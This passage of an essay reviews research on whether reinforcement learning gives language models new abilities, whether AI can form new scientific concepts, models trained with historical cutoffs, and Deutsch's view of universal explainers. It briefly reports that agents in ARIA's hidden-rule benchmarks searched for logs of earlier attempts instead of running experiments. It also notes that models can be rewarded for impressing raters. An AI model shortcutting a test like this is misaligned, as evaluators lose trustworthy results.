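Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems. Its pass@1 on those problems rose from 9.9 to 42.5 percent, while its pass@256 fell from 67.2 to 64.3 percent. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 when it had enough attempts. Its trained counterpart solved 19, all of them among the 23. The researchers concluded that the base model sets the limit on what its trained version can do. By contrast, a model distilled from a stronger model's written solutions scored above its own base model at every k.

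The paper's conclusion is somewhat stronger than its results support. Three of the six training algorithms it compared scored above the untrained model at k = 256 on held-out problems, though by less than a point. In one set of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved one that the untrained model had not. The evidence that the untrained model could easily have written the trained model's solutions comes from only two problems. Still, a broad new ability would not easily explain a fourfold gain at k = 1 alongside a small loss at k = 256.

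Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 38 to 55 percent and left its pass@64 at 77 percent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterward. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 tries. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar narrowing for factual questions, as we would expect, since marking an answer wrong does not supply the correct fact.

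The broadest replication, *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), compared 14 base models of 3 to 35 billion parameters with the versions their developers released after further training. The researchers chose tasks that require using tools over many steps, such as shopping on a simulated website, because base models have seen little text of this kind and might need further training to succeed at all. But given a simple prompt and a lenient way of reading their commands, the base models often solved more tasks than the trained versions when each was allowed 128 attempts. Further training made Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 more consistent on the shopping tasks, in both success and failure. The share it solved every time rose from 0 to 26 percent, and the share it never solved rose from 12 to 44 percent.

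This comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the developers also used other kinds of training and did not publish their exact methods. In their main comparison, Oh and colleagues also switched off the long written reasoning that many of the trained models normally use, which removes much of what reinforcement learning is supposed to improve.

### Lucky answers

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 64 percent chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 tries, the number Yue and colleagues allowed on this test. A weak model that narrows the range a little before guessing will score even higher. Oh and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues (2026) that raises this objection about lucky guesses, and it is one reason they preferred tasks in which the intermediate steps count.

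Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They read through the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems, and found at least one sound solution by the untrained model for 24 of 25. For the AIME, they first removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning. Among the hard problems that the untrained model then solved, they could clearly judge six, and five of those had a sound solution, but six is a very small sample. The coding results are better evidence because a program that passes a whole set of tests is rarely a lucky guess, and the untrained models caught up there too. So luck inflates the competition scores at large k, but it doesn't explain the pattern.

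### Evidence that training can add something

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that pass@256 is biased against reinforcement learning from the start. If even one of a problem's eight training attempts succeeds, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and its estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which differs from 1 only in the fifteenth decimal place. More training on that problem therefore cannot raise its pass@256, but it can narrow the model's range of approaches so that the model no longer solves some other problems. In their run on a 7-billion-parameter model, over the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems, pass@1 on two harder test sets rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

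Despite that decline, they found that the model solved some problems during training that the base model had failed 256 times. A larger number went from solved to unsolved. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model with a success rate of 1 in 500 will fail 256 times in a row about 60 percent of the time. For a better test, they trained only on problems with no successes so far, making the model less likely to repeat its failed attempts. Unlike GRPO, their procedure can learn from a group of attempts that all fail. This training raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult problems. But their finished method, which builds on the idea, gained 0.4 points or less on three of four test sets. On the fourth, the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, the number solved rose from 16 to 19. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports similar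 evidence. At k = 512, a model did worse than its base after GRPO but better than its base after learning only from failures.

ProRL, by Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), trains models with reinforcement learning for much longer. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) cites it as the main case for the optimistic view and notes that ProRL's gains beyond the base model came on tasks where the base model did poorly, such as puzzles with letters arranged in a grid. Such tasks are a natural place to look for new abilities, because the base model can already use most of the methods needed for ordinary mathematics.

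Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine known skills. They invented operations on strings of text so that the model could not have seen them in pretraining. After the model had learned each operation separately, they rewarded it for applying them in sequence, and it then managed longer sequences than it had practiced. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) lists this result and ProRL as evidence of behavior that base models don't reach even with extensive sampling. The result matters because much of mathematics consists of applying known operations in a new order.

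Tasks with many steps have produced the clearest gains. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a class of tool-use tasks on which the model without RL training scored 36 percent at k = 1, against 34 for the trained model. The trained model passed it at about k = 4, and its lead grew as k increased, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had seen. *KARL* (2026) reports gains at every k for document-search agents built on GLM 4.5 Air, a model with about 106 billion parameters.

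Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found the same on four kinds of interactive task and looked into the cause. When the trained and untrained models were put in the same situation, the trained model chose the better next step in 47 percent of cases on a coding task and 43 percent on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into a hole. Right after a mistake, though, it chose better in about two thirds of cases. Starting from identical mistakes, it finished the coding task 38.5 percent of the time, against 22.9 percent for the untrained model. The untrained model might have taken most of the same individual steps, but it was very unlikely to take the whole series.

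Oh and colleagues also trained a model on FrozenLake, but its pass@128 fell from 89 to 74 percent. The two groups used different models and settings, and Zhu and colleagues show that the advantage depends on how many steps the agent may take and can disappear when it has only a few. Since the results change direction with such details, they don't support a general law either way.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that the question may have no single answer, because the effect of training depends on what the base model could already do. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), for example, reinforcement learning raised pass@32 when it began directly from a pretraining checkpoint, but slightly lowered it when the model had first been trained on written solutions to the same problems.

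Yue and colleagues' finding has held up well for short training runs on mathematics with small and medium-sized models, but not as a general limit. Nobody outside the large companies can test whether the limit applies to the leading models, which go through far more reinforcement learning than any model in these experiments. Oh and colleagues leave open whether heavier training goes further.

### When sharpening is enough

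The distinction between sharpening old abilities and adding new ones is less clear than the dispute suggests. Before training, AlphaZero chose its moves more or less at random, so it had some chance of playing any possible game, including a perfect one. But with about 250 legal moves at each turn, the chance that a random player makes one particular series of 75 Go moves is about 1 in 10^180. Training could be described as sharpening the random player's distribution, even though no one would have found those moves by letting it play more games.

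A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so training adds a new ability in practice if it makes likely something that no feasible number of attempts would have produced before. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2 saves computing time, while raising it to 1 in 2 from 1 in 10^20 adds a new ability in this sense. If the starting chance was below 1 in 256, pass@256 can't measure how far below.

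Exaggerating a model's existing preferences does not reproduce what training does, either. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 120 AIME problems with a sampling method that favors whole answers to which the base model already gives high probability, much as a low temperature favors likely tokens. It did no better than taking the most likely token each time, whereas reinforcement learning had raised the same model's accuracy from 10 to 19 percent. They then let the base model write the answers but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90 percent of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35 percent by itself. Some of the improvement thus comes from how the answer begins, and the rest comes from a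 small number of choices that the base model would usually make differently.

### The problem of the first success

Reinforcement learning requires the model to succeed at least occasionally. If its chance of solving a problem is one in a billion, a million attempts give it only about a one in a thousand chance of at least one success. Raising that chance to one half takes nearly 700 million attempts. According to Yue and colleagues, the search would be hopeless without the sensible first guesses that pretraining supplies, but pretraining also keeps the model close to familiar approaches, since most departures from them produce nonsense and earn a penalty.

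Long tasks can have success rates this low even when no single step is very hard. If a problem takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete all 30 about once in a billion tries. A curriculum gets around this by starting with short problems. A five-step version succeeds once in 32 tries, often enough to learn from. If practice on short versions raises the model's accuracy to 90 percent per step, it will solve the full problem about once in 24 tries, which is often enough for ordinary training to work. AlphaZero didn't need a hand-designed curriculum because its opponent improved at the same rate as it did.

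Partial credit is another way to address the same problem. If eight attempts all fail, an all-or-nothing verifier gives each a zero. A verifier that counts the correct steps before the first error can tell the attempts apart, and training can then favor those that got furthest.

These methods can make a large difference. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, training in stages brought a model to a 100 percent success rate on one family of synthetic problems built to require a strategy the model did not have. Cai and colleagues used a curriculum to raise pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. However, in each of the three rounds of their curriculum, a stronger model wrote solutions to 20 problems near the edge of the trained model's ability, so the first successes on the hardest problems came partly from the stronger model.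 That won't work at the frontier, where there is no stronger model and no person who knows the answer.

Partial credit and curricula also depend on recognizing progress before the goal is reached. On FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues could compute exactly how good each step was, and rewarding good steps made their agent much less dependent on having many turns. On a tool-use test where no such calculation exists, more detailed rewards did no better than a single reward at the end. An open problem in mathematics may have easier special cases to practice on, but if the proof needs a new idea, there may be no visible progress until someone has it.

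### Learning from experience instead of people

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, take AlphaZero's success as a guide to what should come next. They argue that progress from human data is slowing because the best data is nearly used up, and that imitation can't produce discoveries beyond what people understand. They say agents should instead learn mostly from long streams of their own actions and the results, with rewards that come from the world, such as exam results, sales or measurements of someone's health.

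Much of their case is that if a person scores an agent's plan before anyone tries it, the agent can learn to propose only what the person already recognizes as good. Suppose a chemist rates proposed catalysts by how promising they look. An agent trained on those ratings will learn the chemist's preferences, including the mistaken ones, whereas one trained on measured yields can discover that a catalyst the chemist would have rated poorly works. Rewarding an agent with human ratings therefore limits it in the same way as training it to imitate people, and measuring the result removes that limit.

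Despite their doubts about current methods, Yue and colleagues also regard continued interaction with an environment as a promising way past the base model's limits. But experience outside games and software is slow to gather. Chen and colleagues' small training run used about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each problem in each of 20 passes, or about 1.2 million attempts in total. A laboratory that could test 100 catalysts a day would need about 33 years to run that many tests. Simulation helps where people know the relevant laws well enough to write a simulator, but a model trained in one also learns the simulator's errors.

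Learning from experience can still start from human data. The essay's leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people, which made its first successes possible, and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. Reinforcement learning on language models also starts from human data and adds experience, so the disagreement is mainly about the proportions of the two and how much of the world can be used to verify a model's answers.

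### From checkable work to the rest

Most important work cannot be checked quickly. *SARL* (2026) calls this a bottleneck for the current method, which depends on tasks with an objective right answer. People may dispute for decades whether a legal strategy was wise or a historical explanation is correct. This bottleneck would matter less if training on mathematics and code also made a model better at such questions.

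Gains from reinforcement learning do carry over between similar tasks. When Yue and colleagues trained a model on one set of competition problems, its pass@1 on a different set rose from about 35 to 75 percent. But part of that gain comes from learning to put the answer where it will be graded, since Chen and colleagues found that base models scored higher when the grader accepted a correct answer anywhere in the response. Gains carry over less to dissimilar tasks. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, training on tool use made no systematic difference to competition-style mathematics. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reinforcement learning on mathematics left the model's scores in other subjects about the same.

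Those other subjects still had answer keys. There is much less evidence about work that no one can check, partly because measuring improvement requires a reliable judge, and if one existed, developers could use it as a verifier. That obstacle will be hard to remove. Human ratings can substitute for a judge up to the raters' own level. Beyond that level, a model that had become wiser than its raters could receive the same scores as one that had become better at impressing them.

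Habits learned on checkable problems, such as noticing a mistake and starting again, may help in every field. The results of Zhu and colleagues make this plausible, since error recovery was the skill their agents learned best. But if little carries over, abilities beyond human reach should appear first where answers can be checked easily and with certainty, as they did in Go. Such abilities could be far advanced in mathematics and programming before there was any sign of them in law or history.

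## Whether models can form concepts that people have not supplied

Even in reinforcement learning, people choose the problems and usually the concepts used to state them. Some of the largest advances in science consisted of new concepts. Nobody before Newton could have solved a problem about universal gravitation, because nobody had that concept. According to the abstraction barrier hypothesis, which Genewein and colleagues discuss, models trained on human concepts cannot make advances of this kind.

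On this view, current models get concepts such as force and causality ready-made from human writing, while people needed millennia of observation and experiment to work them out. A model can absorb and recombine such concepts quickly, but it cannot form one from raw observation. Rising benchmark scores would then reflect mastery of what people already know and can check, and would be a poor guide to ability beyond that. Genewein and colleagues treat this as an open question. The argument combines a philosophical premise about experience with an empirical claim about what current models do, and either could be wrong without the other being wrong.

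### Whether making symbols requires experience

The premise comes from Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of their report. His paper *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) argues that running a program cannot make a computer conscious. The voltages in a chip vary continuously. Lerchner holds that they amount to a computation only if someone sorts them into a finite set of states, such as 0 and 1, and takes those states to mean something, and that only an agent with experiences can do this. He concludes that computation presupposes experience and cannot produce it. Genewein and colleagues apply the same idea to discovery. If turning physical reality into symbols requires experience, a program without experience can rearrange the symbols it has but cannot add a basic new one.

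*Computation Enables Action*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the conclusion about consciousness, arguing that there is nothing magical about biological brains. But even if Lerchner is right about consciousness, the conclusion about discovery doesn't follow. He distinguishes simulating a mind from having one, and objects only to the claim that a program can have one. Suppose a program that experiences nothing prints an equation containing a quantity nobody has used before, and the equation predicts experimental results that no earlier theory could. Physicists could measure the quantity, name it and teach it to students, whether or not the program understood anything.

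A camera turns continuous light into numbers without experiencing it. Lerchner could answer that people did the mapping, because engineers chose the grid of pixels. But networks trained on pixels learn to detect edges, fur and faces, which the grid doesn't define. If people only have to supply a grid, the requirement that people do the mapping is easy to meet.

### What would count as a new concept

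The empirical claim that current models only recombine human concepts is hard to test as it stands, because almost any concept looks like a combination of older ones once someone has defined it. The mathematical concept of a group, for example, changed algebra, although its definition uses only ideas that were already familiar: a collection of things and a way of combining any two of them that obeys a few simple rules.

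*Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) judges AI by three kinds of creativity distinguished by Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing framework, as AlphaZero did when it found new plans under the fixed rules of chess. Transformational creativity changes the framework, so that people can think something the old one excluded. This suggests testing whether a result gave up an assumption that all earlier work on the problem shared, and whether giving it up solved problems that had resisted the old approach.

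Special relativity passes. If one observer assigns an event the time t and the position x, then an observer moving past at speed v assigns it the time

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. The formula was not new in 1905. Henri Poincaré had called t′ a fictitious time, whereas Einstein took it to be time in the ordinary sense, and so gave up the assumption that time is the same for everyone. Since the equation stayed the same, a test that looked only at equations would miss the transformation.

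*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests whether a language model can recognize such a change, in a small experiment with an open model of 20 billion parameters. The model had to say which of two candidate theories reinterpreted the existing facts, in three historical cases and two invented ones. It was right in 87 percent of 60 trials when it could see the real names, and in 48 percent when the researchers had replaced them, which is no better than chance. Only relativity was still recognizable without the names, because of the square root in its formula. The model seems to have remembered the history without being able to make the judgment, though a much stronger model might do better. The same problem could also affect studies such as *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, which restates known discoveries as puzzles without the field's vocabulary. A model that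 solves such a puzzle may have recognized the discovery.

Budd and Scarfe consider the output of language models highly derivative. They say that the models recognize good solutions much more readily than they produce them, and that recent progress came largely from constraints people added from outside. Some results fit this description. In a physics result from early 2026 that Anthropic (2026) discusses, people found the problem and the model did the exploratory work of simplifying and generalizing complicated formulas.

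Other results fit less well with the claim that models only recombine what people gave them. In May 2026 an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, quotes Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, who calls this real conceptual progress. He says the AI mostly combined ideas already in the literature but also introduced some new, small-scale abstractions. If he is right, the claim is already false in mathematics, at least for small concepts, though nothing he describes amounts to a transformation.

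### The jump to general relativity

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind gives the most detailed argument that language models cannot transform a science. Zahavy follows the philosopher Charles Peirce in dividing reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case. For example, dropped objects fall, so this apple will fall if you drop it. Induction infers the rule from many cases. Abduction starts from a surprising fact and proposes an explanation, such as an unseen planet that pulls another off course.

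Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he also thinks they can perform ordinary abduction, as when a doctor picks the known disease that best fits the symptoms. He thinks they lack "manipulative abduction", in which a person mentally acts out a situation and arrives at an explanation that no words exist for yet.

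Zahavy's example is general relativity. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed elevator that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of objects, the floor rises to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, just as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, which physicists call the equivalence principle. He had this idea in 1907 and needed eight more years to find the theory's equations. Zahavy believes that a current model could plausibly find the equations if given Einstein's assumptions. It might even have spotted the mistake about weak gravitational fields that delayed Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann by two years.

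The idea itself is harder to explain. Some AI researchers regard discovery as a kind of data compression, in which a good theory is a short program that reproduces the observations. Zahavy replies that in 1907 there was almost nothing left to compress. Newton's theory of gravity had one known failure: Mercury's orbit turned 43 seconds of arc per century more than the theory predicted. The discrepancy per orbit was about a tenth of a second of arc, the width of a coin seen from 50 kilometers away. A network that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce. The simplest way to remove what remained was to add a hidden planet, and astronomers did propose one, called Vulcan. Curved spacetime, by contrast, made the theory more complicated for years before it simplified anything.

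This is a good argument against expecting a curve-fitting program to produce a theory of gravity, but it is weaker against a model that reasons. Einstein was motivated by a contradiction between Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance, and special relativity, which does not allow this. Zahavy agrees that a modern AI could plausibly find such conflicts in the scientific literature, much as it finds bugs in code. A model could then look for ways to remove a contradiction without new data, and a developer could reward it for doing so.

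Einstein's story also doesn't establish that the jump requires a body. He reported that words played no role in his thinking, and Zahavy infers that he relied on remembered sensations of falling. But the elevator thought experiment takes only a few sentences to describe, and a reader who has never been in an elevator can follow it. Zahavy runs no experiment, and he limits his proposal to the physical sciences. In mathematics, he says, exploration would take place in an abstract landscape instead of the physical world.

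### Learning from the world instead of from text

Zahavy's remedy is a world model, a learned simulation in which an AI can act and see what happens. He cites Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which makes the general case for this approach. LeCun argues that children and animals learn most of what they know about objects and motion by watching and acting, and that text leaves much of this out because writers take it for granted. His proposed system would learn from video and other sensory data by predicting an abstract summary of each scene, rather than details such as every leaf on a tree. It would also try out actions in its model before taking them. To predict well, it would have to discover for itself which features of the world matter. That would address the abstraction barrier directly, because no person would have named the features.

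Zahavy adds that a system needs to act as well as watch. A video generator shows a dropped apple falling because that is what happens in most videos of dropped apples. To repeat Einstein's thought experiment, the system has to be able to cut the elevator's cable. He sees a beginning in Genie, a DeepMind model that generates interactive environments.

Developers can already train models on data that no person wrote. Some models learn from protein sequences, which are a product of evolution. AlphaZero learned from its own games, and researchers have extracted chess concepts from it that were new to grandmasters. Zahavy mentions AI Physicist, which rediscovered conservation laws from simulated motion, and a method that recovers the equations behind a set of measurements. These examples show that a machine can get a concept out of raw data. However, the physics programs found only what physicists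 already knew, and they worked in small worlds with plenty of clean data.

A model trained by Mullainathan and his colleagues clearly failed to find Newton's law of gravitation, although every simulated planetary system in its training data obeyed it. 张 reports that the model came up with a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong. The model had plenty of data, so a shortage cannot explain the failure. It had learned to predict orbits, and a collection of local tricks was enough for that. By contrast, the equation-recovering method searches specifically for a formula with few terms. Mullainathan suggests judging AI systems by the simplicity and range of their theories as well as by their predictions. The training objective may thus matter as much as the kind of data.

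### A model that had read only pre-Newtonian science

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment about a model trained with modern methods on as much text as today's models, but with no scientific knowledge from Newton's time or later. They think it highly improbable that such a model, lacking the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism, could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

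They are surely right, but people in 1680 couldn't have done so either. Quantum mechanics explains the colors of light that hot gases give off and how metals release electrons, which nobody had measured in 1680. People needed more than two centuries of new instruments and experiments to develop the theory. If the model fails for lack of evidence, that doesn't show it can't form concepts.

A fairer question is whether the model could have taken Newton's own next step. By 1680, Johannes Kepler had found that the square of a planet's period T is proportional to the cube of its distance r from the Sun. Christiaan Huygens had worked out that a body moving in a circle at speed v accelerates toward the center at v²/r. The speed is the circumference divided by the period, 2πr/T, so

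a = v²/r = 4π²r/T²

Since T² is proportional to r³, the acceleration is proportional to r/r³, or 1/r². The Sun's pull therefore weakens with the square of the distance. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's center as an apple on a tree, so if the same pull acts on both, the Moon should accelerate 1/3,600 as much as the apple, or 0.0027 meters per second squared. This matches the Moon's orbit.

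Every step combines things that were in print. A current model could do the algebra instantly, and several of Newton's contemporaries had also arrived at the inverse-square law. Newton's new contribution was the idea that an apple and the Moon obey one law, together with the mathematics to derive the elliptical orbits. This supports the reply that human concepts also arise by recombination. General relativity also combined earlier work. Zahavy's own history includes Bernhard Riemann's measure of curvature, Max von Laue's description of energy and momentum, and a form of equation that goes back to Siméon Poisson.

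The hard part is picking the right combination of concepts. With 10,000 concepts there are about 50 million pairs and 170 billion sets of three, nearly all of them useless. 张 concludes that AI is getting better at finding patterns but is still not good at judging which puzzles deserve a long struggle. That may be a real weakness, but better training could reduce it, unlike a barrier in principle.

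### Models with a historical cutoff

Nobody can run the thought experiment as stated because far too little pre-Newtonian text exists, but later cutoffs are possible. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Researchers train models with historical cutoffs from scratch because telling a modern model to forget the intervening years is not a substitute. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, cites work arguing that prompting and fine-tuning don't remove anachronisms.

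Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to running Hassabis's test. He trained a model on text from before 1900, described the photoelectric effect to it, and gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment. According to 张, the model mostly failed and imitated the style of old physics books. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. But Newton had already described light as a stream of particles, so the model may have been repeating an old theory. Hla also supplied the elevator thought experiment himself, and that is the jump Zahavy says is missing.

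The other models are also small. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from 260 billion tokens of English written before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish models of this type, lists the Ranke-4B family, with 4 billion parameters, 80 billion training tokens and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *GPT-1905*, a later version of Hla's model, learned from about 40 billion tokens.

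Luo and colleagues tested several of them on difficult grade-school science questions, on which random guessing scores about 25 percent. They included a modern model, Qwen3-4B, for comparison.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 22.0% |
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% |
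| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

Some of the questions assume later knowledge, which is unfair to the old models. When Levine and colleagues removed such questions from their own tests, the gap between talkie and an otherwise identical model trained on web text shrank by about half. Even so, a model that does no better than guessing on school science would fail to discover relativity whether or not there is an abstraction barrier, so its failure is almost no evidence about the barrier.

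Transcription errors are part of the problem. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learns only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70 percent. Newer transcription software is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

Such leaks could also make a success meaningless. Talkie has some information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency in 1936, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern material can get in through misdated documents, later introductions and footnotes, or library stamps. It can also get in when developers turn the base model into an assistant. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models as a judge and a conversation partner at that stage. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by allowing training answers to contain only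 words from a source passage, apart from a short list of words like "the", but they don't think they can eliminate every leak.

In a more modest test, Levine and colleagues showed talkie a few examples of Python, a programming language created decades after its cutoff, and asked for new programs. It solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, it was shown a function that shifts each letter forward five places and wrote the inverse by changing a plus to a minus. Larger models of the same kind did slowly but steadily better. This improvement is weak evidence against a fixed limit, though none of the solutions went beyond combining concepts people had supplied.

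Levine and colleagues estimate that over a trillion tokens of historical text are available, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be far weaker than the models now doing research mathematics. Even a strong model's failure to discover general relativity would be hard to interpret, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to discover it.

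Testing AI in invented worlds avoids much of this problem. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes testing whether AI systems can find simple theories of artificial worlds whose hidden laws appear in no book. If AI did well there but found nothing comparable in real physics, that might be because the remaining laws of physics are too complicated or too hard to test. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, has built benchmarks in which agents have to work out the rules of a hidden simulation. In early runs, some agents looked for logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments.

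### Collectives and the speed of experiments

Genewein and colleagues suggest that a large collective of models could get past a barrier that stops each single model, but this depends on what the barrier is. If computation could never produce a new basic concept, a million copies would produce none either. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, a million independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Someone would then have to recognize the good idea among a million bad ones. Human science works somewhat like this, since most scientists never introduce an important concept, but scientists collectively test new concepts and keep the few that work.

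In the physical sciences, recognizing the good idea usually takes an experiment. Genewein and colleagues call this the embodied bottleneck. New concepts have to be tested against reality, and faster computers don't speed up physical processes. Chemical reactions take time, heavy objects are slow to move, and nobody can simulate a new organism or the weather precisely over long periods. Suppose an AI has 1,000 theories that fit everything known so far, and each experiment rules out half of those remaining. It needs about ten experiments to get down to one theory. If each takes three months and depends on the result of the last, the search takes two and a half years, however fast the AI thinks.

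The delay is sometimes shorter, because old data can test a new idea. In November 1915 Einstein showed that his theory explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. But to test his prediction that the Sun would bend starlight, he had to wait for Arthur Eddington's observations of the 1919 eclipse. A faster thinker could have developed the theory sooner and chosen better experiments, but would still have had to wait for an eclipse.

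Mathematical results can be checked without waiting for a physical observation such as an eclipse. A proof checker can confirm a result within minutes or hours, though this does not show whether a new definition is worth having. If models can form important concepts that people lack, the clearest early examples may therefore come from mathematics.

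## Whether speed, memory and numbers add up to a difference in kind

The abstraction barrier, if it exists, limits only machines, but the physicist David Deutsch claims that no mind of any sort could be better than ours in kind. On his view, the only advantages an AI could have over a person are speed, memory and the number of copies that developers could run. Even if he is right, those advantages might allow AI to reach some results that people never could.

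### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch starts from Alan Turing's 1936 result that a machine with a small set of basic operations and enough memory can run any program that any other computer can run. There is no higher class of computer. A pocket calculator falls below this class because it can do only the few things its makers built into it. A home computer from 1985 belongs to it, and although a supercomputer is far faster, the home computer could compute everything the supercomputer can, given enough time and storage.

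Deutsch thinks minds have a similar threshold, and that people are above it. A mind above the threshold, which he calls a universal explainer, can create and criticize explanations of anything. He thinks people could understand anything an alien or an AI could, if they had enough time and used paper or computers to extend their memory. He thinks believing that some part of nature is forever beyond human understanding is no better than believing in the supernatural.

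The claim about computers is established mathematics, but extending it to minds is less certain. To produce one token, GPT-3 does about two arithmetic operations for each of its 175 billion parameters. A person doing one operation every ten seconds without sleeping would need about 110,000 years for that token and 110 million years for a thousand-token answer, and even then would not know why the answer was right.

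Deutsch could reply that people understand things by looking for a short, higher-level explanation rather than by tracing single operations. For example, they explain a chess program's move by the threat it creates. This usually works, but some truths may have no explanation short enough for a person to learn. Logicians have proved that some short theorems have only enormously long proofs.

Human working memory is also very small. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated that people can keep only about four items in mind at once. We get around this by grouping items and taking notes, but we still have to read the notes back a few items at a time. Suppose a discovery depends on noticing how four facts out of 1,000 fit together. Checking all of the roughly 41 billion sets of four, at a minute each, would take about 345,000 working years, more than the 200,000 person-years that DeepMind allows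 its hypothetical experts. Good scientists rule out nearly all the combinations without looking at them, but their judgment works best when the answer resembles something they have seen before. A system that could hold all 1,000 facts at once would depend less on such judgment.

A larger memory may also be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep abstractions because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that limit may not need such abstractions, and so may never learn to form them.

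Deutsch agrees that people differ in kind from chimpanzees and places the threshold between the two, so the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't refute him. A chimpanzee's brain has about a third of the volume of a human brain and is built from much the same kinds of cells. More of the same material may therefore have produced a difference in kind, and could do so again, or our ancestors may have crossed the only threshold there is. We can't tell which from one example. Introspection doesn't help either, because if we lack something, we may be no more able to describe it than chimpanzees are to describe what they lack.

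Whether Deutsch is right may not matter to whether AI can be qualitatively superhuman. His claim is about what people could eventually understand with the help of machines, while the test used here is about what people could have produced in practice without the AI. Following a proof is much easier than finding it, so people might understand every result an AI showed them and still have been unable to find some of them on their own.

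### A scale with no steps

Deutsch thinks intelligence has a single threshold, with no further levels above it. The Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every computable task, instead places intelligence on a scale without thresholds. The maximum score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, one of Genewein's co-authors.

AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes. It gives a program of length ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. As observations come in, it shifts weight toward the programs that predicted them, then picks the actions with the highest expected reward under the programs that remain. No agent can have a higher score, but no computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever produce an output. Genewein and colleagues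 note that computable approximations improve with more computation, but the resources that brute-force versions need for each equal gain grow very rapidly.

Nothing in this definition puts people near the top of the scale. The scale is continuous, but that doesn't rule out differences in kind in practice. Jump height is also continuous, yet a hundred people who can each clear a one-meter bar can't together clear a two-meter bar. A gradual improvement in an individual's ability can therefore make it possible to do something that no number of less able individuals could do.

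### Limits on any intelligence

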